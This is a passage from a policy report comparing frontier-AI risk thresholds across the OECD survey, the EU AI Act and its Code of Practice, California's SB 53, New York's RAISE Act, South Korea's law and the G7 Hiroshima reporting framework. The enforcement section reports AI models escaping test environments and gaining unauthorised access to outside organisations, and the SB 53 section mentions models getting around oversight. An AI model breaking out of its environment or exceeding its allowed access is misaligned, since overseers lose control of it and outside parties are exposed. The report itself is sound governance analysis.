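The survey is also geographically narrow. Of the respondents who gave their location, 31.0% lived in the United States, 16.4% in the United Kingdom and 13.8% in France, 61% in total. Another 5.2% lived in Canada. Schuett and colleagues group all other countries together, so the survey can't show whether experts in China or India, for example, share these views. Governments there have good reason not to treat the averages as an international consensus.

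About 160 people answered the first statements, but dropouts reduced this to about 113 by the last, so the averages for different questions come from different groups. The paper's participant counts are also inconsistent. It lists 116 people who finished and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171 instead of 166. The error is too small to change the main findings, but it leaves the exact completion rate unclear.

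A more basic problem is that the survey was designed as if thresholds were useful. Respondents could say which qualities thresholds should have, but were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and some respondents questioned this in their written comments. Most of the statements were also worded as proposals, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so an average of 1.0 on such a statement is weaker evidence of support than it appears.

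Schuett had also co-written the risk threshold paper with Koessler and Anderljung, and several survey statements closely resemble its proposals. This could have biased the results towards the paper's position. But the lukewarm score for using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds went against that position, which makes that result more believable.

Some findings, such as the rejection of thresholds set by companies alone, are strong enough to hold despite these problems. Its score of −1.43 is far from neutral, and respondents had to disagree with the statement to produce it. Small differences, such as that between 1.19 for intergovernmental organisations and 1.12 for companies, mean very little. Schuett and colleagues call the results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

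### The November 2024 meeting

On 14 November 2024, about a month after the survey closed, Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Eunseo Dana Choi of the OECD presented early results to the Expert Group on AI Futures. According to the OECD, participants discussed whether thresholds are the right tool at all, a question that was not in the survey.

They also said that thresholds should take account of how people use AI in particular sectors. This is hard to combine with a limit on the model itself, because a hospital and a games studio may use the same general-purpose model, and its developer can't train it to two different limits. Sector regulators could set thresholds for the hospital's use, but those would not address dangers that arise before anyone deploys the model. Some experts also said they can measure far less than they would like to.

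The project proposed for 2025 would have looked for red lines that were both technically achievable and politically feasible. One expert called it timely because the first provisions of the EU's AI Act were about to apply, but suggested also studying whether bans would block useful applications.

The group preferred scenarios because participants wanted it to concentrate on what it did best. Its earlier work, by contrast, had fed into the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which lists drawing red lines among its ten policy priorities.

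Participants also asked how the group should deal with disagreement among its members. One expert suggested publishing the range of opinions instead of seeking consensus. The threshold survey had done much the same. Publishing a range of opinions makes it easier for an international body to publish on a contested subject, because no government has to accept the results. But governments then receive a list of opinions instead of a recommendation they have agreed on.

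### The Paris session

The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, held a two-hour side event on thresholds on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. One panel discussed whether to use thresholds, and the other discussed how to set them in practice.

The OECD's event announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), described the ultimate aim as greater international consensus "in approaches to risk assessment", a narrower goal than the one ministers had set at Seoul.

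Several participants raised the difficulty of translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose two developers accept the same risk threshold, that a model may add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year. The first assumes that two criminal groups would use its model, and the second assumes that 50 would.

- First developer: 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, so each group's chance of success may rise by 0.5 percentage points.
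- Second developer: 0.01 ÷ 50 = 0.0002, so each group's chance may rise by 0.02 percentage points.

The first developer can allow its model to help each group 25 times as much, although both developers have promised the same level of safety. Each developer must then decide what score on a capability test corresponds to the amount of help it allows, which is also uncertain. A shared risk threshold would therefore produce similar capability thresholds only if developers also shared their assumptions about attackers.

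Two developers with identical capability thresholds may be accepting very different risks if one has far more users or weaker safeguards. According to the OECD's account of the session, uncertainty about this kind of modelling has led to different approaches to setting thresholds.

Participants considered studies with human subjects crucial for tracking known risks and finding new ones. Such studies would help relate a model's test scores to the assistance it gives people in practice.

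The participants also wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to keep working together on thresholds. The session did not produce a draft threshold or a method for translating between different kinds of threshold, and its organisers ended by calling for more research.

### What the OECD has published since

As of December 2026, the OECD had not published a threshold for advanced AI or recommended where governments should set one. Its Expert Group on AI Futures met for the seventh time on 17 March 2025 (OECD, 2025). In January 2026, that was still the latest meeting summarised on the OECD's *AI Futures* page.

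The closest the OECD has come to setting AI risk thresholds is to suggest that companies set their own. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, released in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit, covers suppliers, developers and users of AI. One of its practical examples is for companies to use "risk-tolerance thresholds" to sort risks into low, medium and high and to decide when to investigate further. These examples are optional, and the OECD notes that not all of them suit every situation.

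The guidance does not define any of these levels numerically. It recommends that companies judge the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied, and then consider how likely it is. It also lists uses that other frameworks treat as potentially high-risk, such as those that could make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

This advice is compatible with the survey, in which experts rejected letting companies alone set thresholds, because a company needs internal rules for deciding which problems to examine first, whatever limits a government imposes. But the guidance lets each company choose those rules, so two developers could both follow it and still disagree about whether the same model poses a medium or a high risk.

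## 2025 to 2026: how national and regional laws set their own thresholds

By December 2026, the EU, California, New York and South Korea had adopted laws that use training compute to identify the most advanced AI models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the other three governments use 10^26. None of the four laws limits how capable or risky a model may be. The EU and the two American states leave most of that decision to developers, although large developers can now be fined if they have no safety policy or break the one they wrote.

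### The four laws compared

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies much of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

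| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 22 January 2026 |
| Compute | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Capability or risk | The Commission can designate smaller models | None | None | State-of-the-art technology and a broad, serious risk to life, safety or basic rights |
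| Revenue | None | Full duties only above $500 million a year | Same as California | None |
| Use | Separate rules for high-risk systems | None | None | Separate rules for "high-impact" systems |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the ministry |
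| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, in a draft of 2026 |
| Authority | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Ministry of Science and ICT |
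| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The laws use compute differently. In the EU, 10^25 triggers the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can add smaller models, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. In California and New York, a general-purpose model counts as a "frontier model" based on compute alone, and no official can add a smaller one. In South Korea, a system must reach 10^26 and also meet the two conditions on technology and risk.

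The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's amendment cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, and replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. In both states, the civil penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

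### How the Code of Practice treats acceptable risk

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The EU's Code of Practice offers a procedure for setting that limit, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A provider that doesn't follow the Code or a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, under the article reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

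CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin both describe the main steps. Together with the Code's own text, they give this sequence:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these four risks, it defines tiers in advance. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities, though the provider may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached.
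3. It tests the model and estimates how far its safeguards reduce each risk.
4. It adds a safety margin, to allow for weaknesses in the tests and for people who get around the safeguards.
5. It compares the result with the criteria it set for acceptable risk, both for each risk and for all of them together.
6. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further steps, such as adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, or restricting or withholding the model.

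Suppose a provider's upper tier for cyberattacks begins where a model completes half of a set of simulated attacks on company networks. Its new model completes 45%. After past releases, users found better ways to prompt the provider's models, raising their scores by up to 10 percentage points. Adding a 10-point margin brings the new model's score to 55%, so the provider has to place it in the upper tier and apply the safeguards planned for that tier. These numbers are invented, and the Code contains no equivalents.

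A competitor could start the same tier at 80% and still follow the Code if it could justify the choice. Its model could then need fewer safeguards at the same score. The Code therefore requires providers to explain their reasoning but lets them accept different levels of risk.

CSET accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing it beforehand stops them from adjusting it to suit a particular release. This constraint is real but limited, because a provider can revise its framework between releases if it records and explains the change. The better protection is that the AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, so officials can challenge a weak justification, although they have no agreed figure to compare it with.

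The Code also asks providers to look ahead. METR's (2025) template, based mainly on the Code, has a section for estimating when the company's models will reach higher tiers. An honest forecast would give the AI Office some warning and the provider time to prepare safeguards.

### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines.

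The first cases concern models that escaped from testing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

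On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is disputed whether the Act applies. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market, and the lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its use, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company would also find it harder to rely on the exclusion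 for a model it had already released.

The outcome will affect how useful the EU's compute threshold is as an early warning. If the Act's safety duties begin only at release, a provider might have to notify the Commission about a model months before it has to contain that model properly.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

SB 53 makes it a legal duty to publish the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that the major developers already published frameworks, but that their reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

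A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it:

- defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applies safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
- reviews the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively within the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

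The law defines how large a catastrophe must be, but leaves developers to decide which capabilities could contribute to one and how likely it would have to be to meet a threshold. Two developers could both include the threshold the law requires but set it at different points. For biological weapons, one might set it at a model that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes, and another at a model that can guide the whole process.

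The Code of Practice makes release depend on a finding that the risk is acceptable. SB 53 has no such condition, but it penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General can therefore sue a company that promised to pause above a certain threshold and didn't, whereas under the Seoul commitments the company would have faced only criticism.

This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer with a vague framework makes few commitments it could break, and a developer can change an inconvenient threshold if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading of the law, the Attorney General could act against a developer whose framework had no thresholds, but not against one whose thresholds were too lax. Publicity is the main check on how strict the thresholds are, since researchers and competitors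 can read and compare the frameworks.

New York's framework duty is almost identical, except that the developer must describe its methods "in detail". The state adds more supervision. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years that names their main owners, and they share the cost of the office that administers the law. That office can make rules and require developers to send it their frameworks. With its own staff and funding, it could build the expertise to question a developer's thresholds, although the law gives it no explicit power to set them.

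### South Korea's two tracks

South Korea's law sets separate duties for the most compute-intensive systems and the most sensitive uses. Article 32 imposes safety duties on "high-performance" AI, the category with the 10^26 threshold. Other articles cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, transport and finance. A system that falls into both categories has to meet both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

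Few systems are likely to fall into either category at first. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government knew of no domestic service that counted as high-impact, and that very few models would meet the technical criteria for high-performance AI. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry also promised to suspend fines temporarily.

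In August 2026, the ministry was still working out the details of Article 32. That month the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, commented on a draft notice in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026). Under the draft, a company that modifies a model substantially enough to bring it within the law takes on all the duties of Article 32. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another used 1.5 × 10^25 more to adapt it, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. The second company would then have to assess risks from the original training, although it may never have seen the training data, while the first would have no duties under Article 32.

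BSA is right that this places the burden on the company with less information. It proposes making the second company responsible only for risks created by its own changes. But the original developer would still be below the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the rest of the model. Requiring the original developer to share what it knows would address the problem better.

BSA also asked the ministry to wait for a study group, set up in March 2026, that is reviewing the whole law. The group expects to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion, so South Korea's threshold may change soon after taking effect.

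### Governments without a compute threshold

China regulates generative AI mainly according to how companies offer it, and does not take training compute into account. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A 2024 technical document for these assessments sets numerical thresholds for content. For example, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of prohibited material.

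Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no numerical threshold and no fines. Under the act, the government asks companies to cooperate with its policy, and it can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The UK has no statute with a compute threshold either. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation.

The United States has no federal law on advanced AI, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes this as the background to the two state laws. The classified benchmarks in President Trump's order of June 2026 amount to a capability threshold that outsiders can't check. The experts in the OECD's survey, however, considered outside verification the most important quality of a threshold.

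### One model under each set of rules

The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model from the discussion of compute took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue offers it in all these places.

| Place | Do the rules for advanced models apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | 3.6 times the threshold |
| California | No | 36% of the threshold; revenue makes no difference |
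| New York | No | Same as California |
| South Korea | No | 36% of the threshold; other duties apply if the use is high-impact |
| China | No separate category | A public chatbot would probably need an assessment and registration |
| Japan | No separate category | Only the general duty to cooperate applies |
| UK | No | No statutory threshold |
| US federal government | Unknown | The benchmarks are classified |

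The developer would have to carry out a full assessment for the EU but would have no duties under California's rules for frontier models. SB 53's whistleblower protection could still apply. If the developer had also trained another model above 10^26, it would be a "frontier developer", and the law would also protect safety staff who reported a catastrophic danger from the smaller model.

Further training can change the result. Suppose the developer spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving scores for its attempts at tasks. SB 53 counts these operations, so the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in California, New York and South Korea.

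If a different company did the extra training, California's law would apply to that company as the frontier developer, but not to the original developer. EU law would cover both. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here is 1.2 × 10^25.

Even the three thresholds of 10^26 may not cover the same models. South Korea's draft notice counts computation used to prepare data, unless it didn't materially improve the model. California's SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not data preparation. If a developer used 9.6 × 10^25 operations for training and another 6 × 10^24 to have an older model select the best training texts, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 under the Korean draft, but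 probably only 9.6 × 10^25 under SB 53. Governments could remove this difference by agreeing on a counting method, without changing their views of acceptable risk.

### How international guidance enters these laws

None of the four laws requires developers to follow an OECD recommendation on risk. Several mention international approaches or standards, but the legal weight of these references varies.

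Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". This duty applies to the office, not providers, and the office only has to consider what others have done. An idea has more force once it is in the Code, because signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

Some ideas probably reached the Code through the people who wrote it. The chairs and vice-chairs listed by Samwald and colleagues include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett. The Code relies on capability tiers, with risk estimates as an optional addition, which resembles that paper's advice. This doesn't prove that the paper influenced the Code, since companies were already using capability thresholds.

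A provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, so anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. An ISO standard does not have this effect by itself. The European standards bodies would first have to adopt it, and the Commission would have to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and the AI Act Service Desk's text requires it to respond to technological developments, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It may also consider international factors, such as the 10^26 threshold used elsewhere, but Article 51 does not require it to.

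One of SB 53's two references to international standards requires a developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. New York's law has the same provision.

The other reference could affect the compute threshold itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must take into account "similar thresholds used in international standards", whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Federal law carries more weight, because the department must align its advice with any federal definition that suits the law's purpose. The advice then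 goes to the Legislature, which doesn't have to follow it.

This review gives an international body an unusually clear chance to influence a threshold, but the OECD has none to offer. The department could still use the OECD's work on definitions and the survey's findings on what makes a threshold useful.

California also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following equivalent federal rules, if the Office of Emergency Services approves them. The law has no such option for foreign or international rules, so a company that has reported an incident to the EU must also report it to California if it meets California's definition.

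South Korea's act has articles on technical standards and international cooperation, but they are in the chapter on developing the AI industry, separate from the safety duty in Article 32 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Japan's law has the clearest reference to international norms, though it is one of the weakest laws. Its Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with those norms, but companies face no penalty for departing from the guidelines.

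Governments' copying from each other has mattered more than any of these provisions. South Korea chose 10^26 partly with the American figure in mind, and New York took over much of California's text, including its revenue test. Both states' framework requirements grew out of company practice that the Seoul commitments had encouraged.

### Whether the differences are harmful or useful

Companies complain most about the cost of complying with several laws at once. BSA argues that South Korea's proposed 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents is out of line with the longer deadlines in the EU and California. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because California also has a 24-hour deadline when lives are in imminent danger, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems allow only two days for the most disruptive incidents. A company could also meet every deadline by reporting within the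 shortest one.

Different definitions are harder to deal with, because a company must check each event against several lists of harms and each model against several methods of counting compute. BSA warns that a broad duty to report any risk that materialises could lead companies to assess fewer risks so that they have less to report. This objection is to the wording of the duty, so it would still apply if every country adopted the same wording.

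ITIF, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, objects to using compute thresholds at all. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls South Korea's threshold "blunt" and argues for oversight based on how systems perform. On that view, an international agreement on a 10^26 threshold would only spread a poor rule to more countries.

The differences also leave gaps. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations could be dangerous, but outside the EU none of these compute thresholds would bring it to officials' attention. The EU's rules give other countries some protection, because a provider that adds safeguards for European users may well keep them elsewhere. But a developer can release a model everywhere except the EU.

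The opposite view is that governments know too little to agree on one rule yet and can learn from each other's attempts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon followed it. The two states still differ enough to allow some comparisons. For instance, officials could find out whether reports filed within 72 hours are more useful, or contain more mistakes, than those filed within 15 days.

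That kind of learning depends on evidence that governments have only begun to collect. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will combine the reports and remove names, and the original reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. The summaries may also be hard to compare, since neither law sets common categories. The case for varied rules would be much stronger if governments first agreed on what to record.

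## 2025 to 2026: the G7 and OECD framework for reporting on AI risk

The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, already gives governments a shared form for recording how organisations manage AI risk. Organisations filed 60 reports under it between February 2025 and November 2026. Since May 2026 the form has included a direct question about thresholds, but reporting is voluntary and nobody grades the answers.

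### The code of conduct

G7 leaders began a joint process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Its main result for developers was the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code with 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release.
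3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses.
4. Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and publish policies for managing AI risk.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks.
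9. Give priority to AI that addresses global problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop technical standards, and use them.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the first action, developers should test and correct their systems so that they "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 listed dangers to test for, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Like the OECD in its Recommendation, it did not define "unreasonable". The code also describes AI that poses "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" as not acceptable. That resembles a red line, but a developer can't tell from the text which risks count as "substantial".

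The G7 governments offered the code as guidance while they worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations applied it. The G7 has no permanent staff, so it asked the OECD for help. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the request followed commitments that G7 ministers made in their Trento Declaration of March 2024. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it in summer 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025, the same day as its session on thresholds in Paris.

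### Who reports, and what the OECD checks

Companies that develop, supply or use advanced AI can report, and so can universities and other organisations. They must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). China is none of these, so the Chinese company Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, can't take part.

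The form covers the 11 actions in seven sections: identifying and evaluating risks, managing risks and security, public reporting on AI systems, internal governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes every report in full, under the name of the organisation that submitted it.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate, and it must report again within 12 months.

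The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for reporting late, giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. But since OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, they would have to learn of a false answer from someone else. Removal also has little effect, because it leaves a company in the same position as one that never joined.

| | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
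|---|---|---|
| Questions | 39, mostly answered in free text | 31, many with tick-boxes followed by free text |
| Different roles | Same questions for everyone | Questions marked for model developers, application developers or organisations that use AI |
| Thresholds | No direct question | A tick-box for capability thresholds and a question on thresholds for severe risk |
| AI agents | No direct question | A question on controls, and tick-boxes in other sections |
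| Reports | 25 | 31 between June and September, and four more in November |

### What the form asks about thresholds

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* came closest to covering risk thresholds with a question about how an organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Another question was whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risk.

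The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* addresses thresholds much more directly. Organisations can tick a box in its first question if they require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. In follow-up question 1A, the OECD asks how they define thresholds "at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The wording is nearly that of the companies' Seoul commitments, which a footnote cites, but with the code's "unreasonable" in place of "intolerable". Governments dropped thresholds from their later summit texts, but the OECD now asks companies about them every year.

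The OECD lets organisations choose which type of threshold to describe. They can base limits on capabilities or on the severity of harm, including how far the harm spreads and whether it can be reversed. An organisation without formal thresholds can instead explain how it makes decisions about severe risks. In question 2A, the OECD also asks who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. The answers could show how a company accepts risk in practice.

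None of these questions calls for a figure for acceptable risk, or for disclosure that a model has crossed a threshold. An organisation can therefore describe its procedure in some detail without stating its limits. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under version 1, states that models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and that those with "Critical" capability need them before any further development. OpenAI compares the likelihood and impact of other risks with "defined risk thresholds", and sorts them into acceptable risks, risks that need mitigation and unacceptable risks. The answer doesn't define any of these thresholds, so readers must look in OpenAI's separate safety framework to find out what counts as "High".

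### The first round

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Its September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers only the first 20 because the other five arrived between October and December.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that organisations developing highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Many organisations also reported red-teaming. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. The finding on thresholds added little to what was known about leading companies, because it matched the safety frameworks they had already published.

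In its press release, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations "are developing increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. The first round of reporting is weak evidence of a trend, because there were no earlier answers to compare with and the organisations reported on themselves.

The reports were hard to compare. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. Anthropic referred readers to its website for its methods of evaluating risk. Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 of the reports, found that 13 described practices across the whole organisation, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. An outsider comparing two companies could easily be comparing one's general policy with the other's treatment of a single product.

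Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations didn't clearly separate practices already in use from those they were planning or trying out. Many described red-teaming, but few gave results such as error rates. Some of the leading developers, which face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports, gave less detail than others and linked to their own documents. These links make it hard to track changes over time, because a company can rewrite the linked page without changing its report.

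This was partly because many questions were about whether an organisation does a certain thing, which a company could answer truthfully without explaining how it does it or how well it works.

### The second round

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency of the G7. No French organisation had reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports filed between June and September 2026 came from France. Seven came from Japan, six from the United States and four from Canada. The remaining five came from Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea.

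Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports, as did RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. This range of participants helps the OECD learn how AI is managed across the economy, but it makes the totals less informative about advanced AI, because few of these organisations could train a model anywhere near the compute thresholds set in law.

Some leading developers had no version 2.0 report on the OECD's public list at the end of November. They included Amazon and Mistral AI, which the OECD (2026) had listed at the launch among the organisations that had pledged a report. Amazon's previous report dated from October 2025, more than 12 months earlier. Meta and xAI had not reported in either round.

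In total, 57 organisations had pledged to use the new version, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations preparing a report. Comparing the names on the two OECD lists suggests that fewer than half had filed a report by the end of November. More may follow. The original deadline was 1 September 2026, but the OECD will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

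### What organisations report about AI agents

The most detailed figures from the second round so far concern AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi (1 December 2026), reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or use them.

| What organisations with AI agents report | Number | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
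| How they deal with agents in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessments that cover the whole system around the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row matters most for thresholds. An organisation that assesses the whole system looks at which tools an agent can use, what data and memory it can reach, and which other systems it connects to. A model can be fairly harmless when it only answers questions but dangerous when it can also send emails and change customer records. A capability threshold based on tests of the model alone could miss that difference.

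More than eight organisations may assess the whole system, since Russo and Choi counted only those that described such assessments. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees, so the practice isn't confined to big companies. But the figures don't separate leading developers from other organisations, so they don't show how common the practice is among the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

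The reports also don't show whether a safeguard works. Version 2.0 has boxes for isolated test environments, limits on internet access during tests, and several kinds of control over agents, but a company that ticks a box claims only that it uses the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports in the summer of 2026, when models from both companies escaped from test environments. A regulator trying to prevent another escape would need to know how the environments failed, which a list of measures can't show.

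### How far the framework connects with EU law

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Ségerie and Salter reported on the OECD's blog that 80% of the questions refer to requirements covered by the EU rules, and that 58% of these have "strong or partial alignment".

If the second figure is a share of the first, as the wording suggests, the overlap is smaller than it sounds:

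0.80 × 0.58 = 0.464, or about 46% of all the questions

That 46% also includes partial matches, so the share of questions that closely match an EU requirement is lower still.

A developer that has described its risk tiers to the EU's AI Office, for example, can save time by adapting that description for question 1A. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that version 1 took three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation could find the information and coordinate its staff. Finding the information is probably the larger task for a big company, which will already have done much of it to comply with EU rules.

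But a company that began with the OECD's form would save much less work, because it would still have to give the AI Office far more, including test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The OECD states on its website that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". None of the four laws on advanced AI lets a developer file a Hiroshima report in place of the documents the law requires.

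This limits how much the framework can do about conflicting rules. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce, which has reported in both rounds, complained that countries define risk and transparency differently and called for a common framework and language. A shared form could help governments develop one, but for now companies fill it in on top of their legal paperwork.

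The form brings together commitments that are otherwise scattered. It covers the Seoul thresholds and the promises companies made in New Delhi on usage data and language testing. Organisations can also tick which outside standards they use, including ISO standards, the Code of Practice and the Council of Europe's convention. Officials could use the answers to see which standards companies in several countries already follow, and base new rules on those.

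### Whether unchecked reports are worth having

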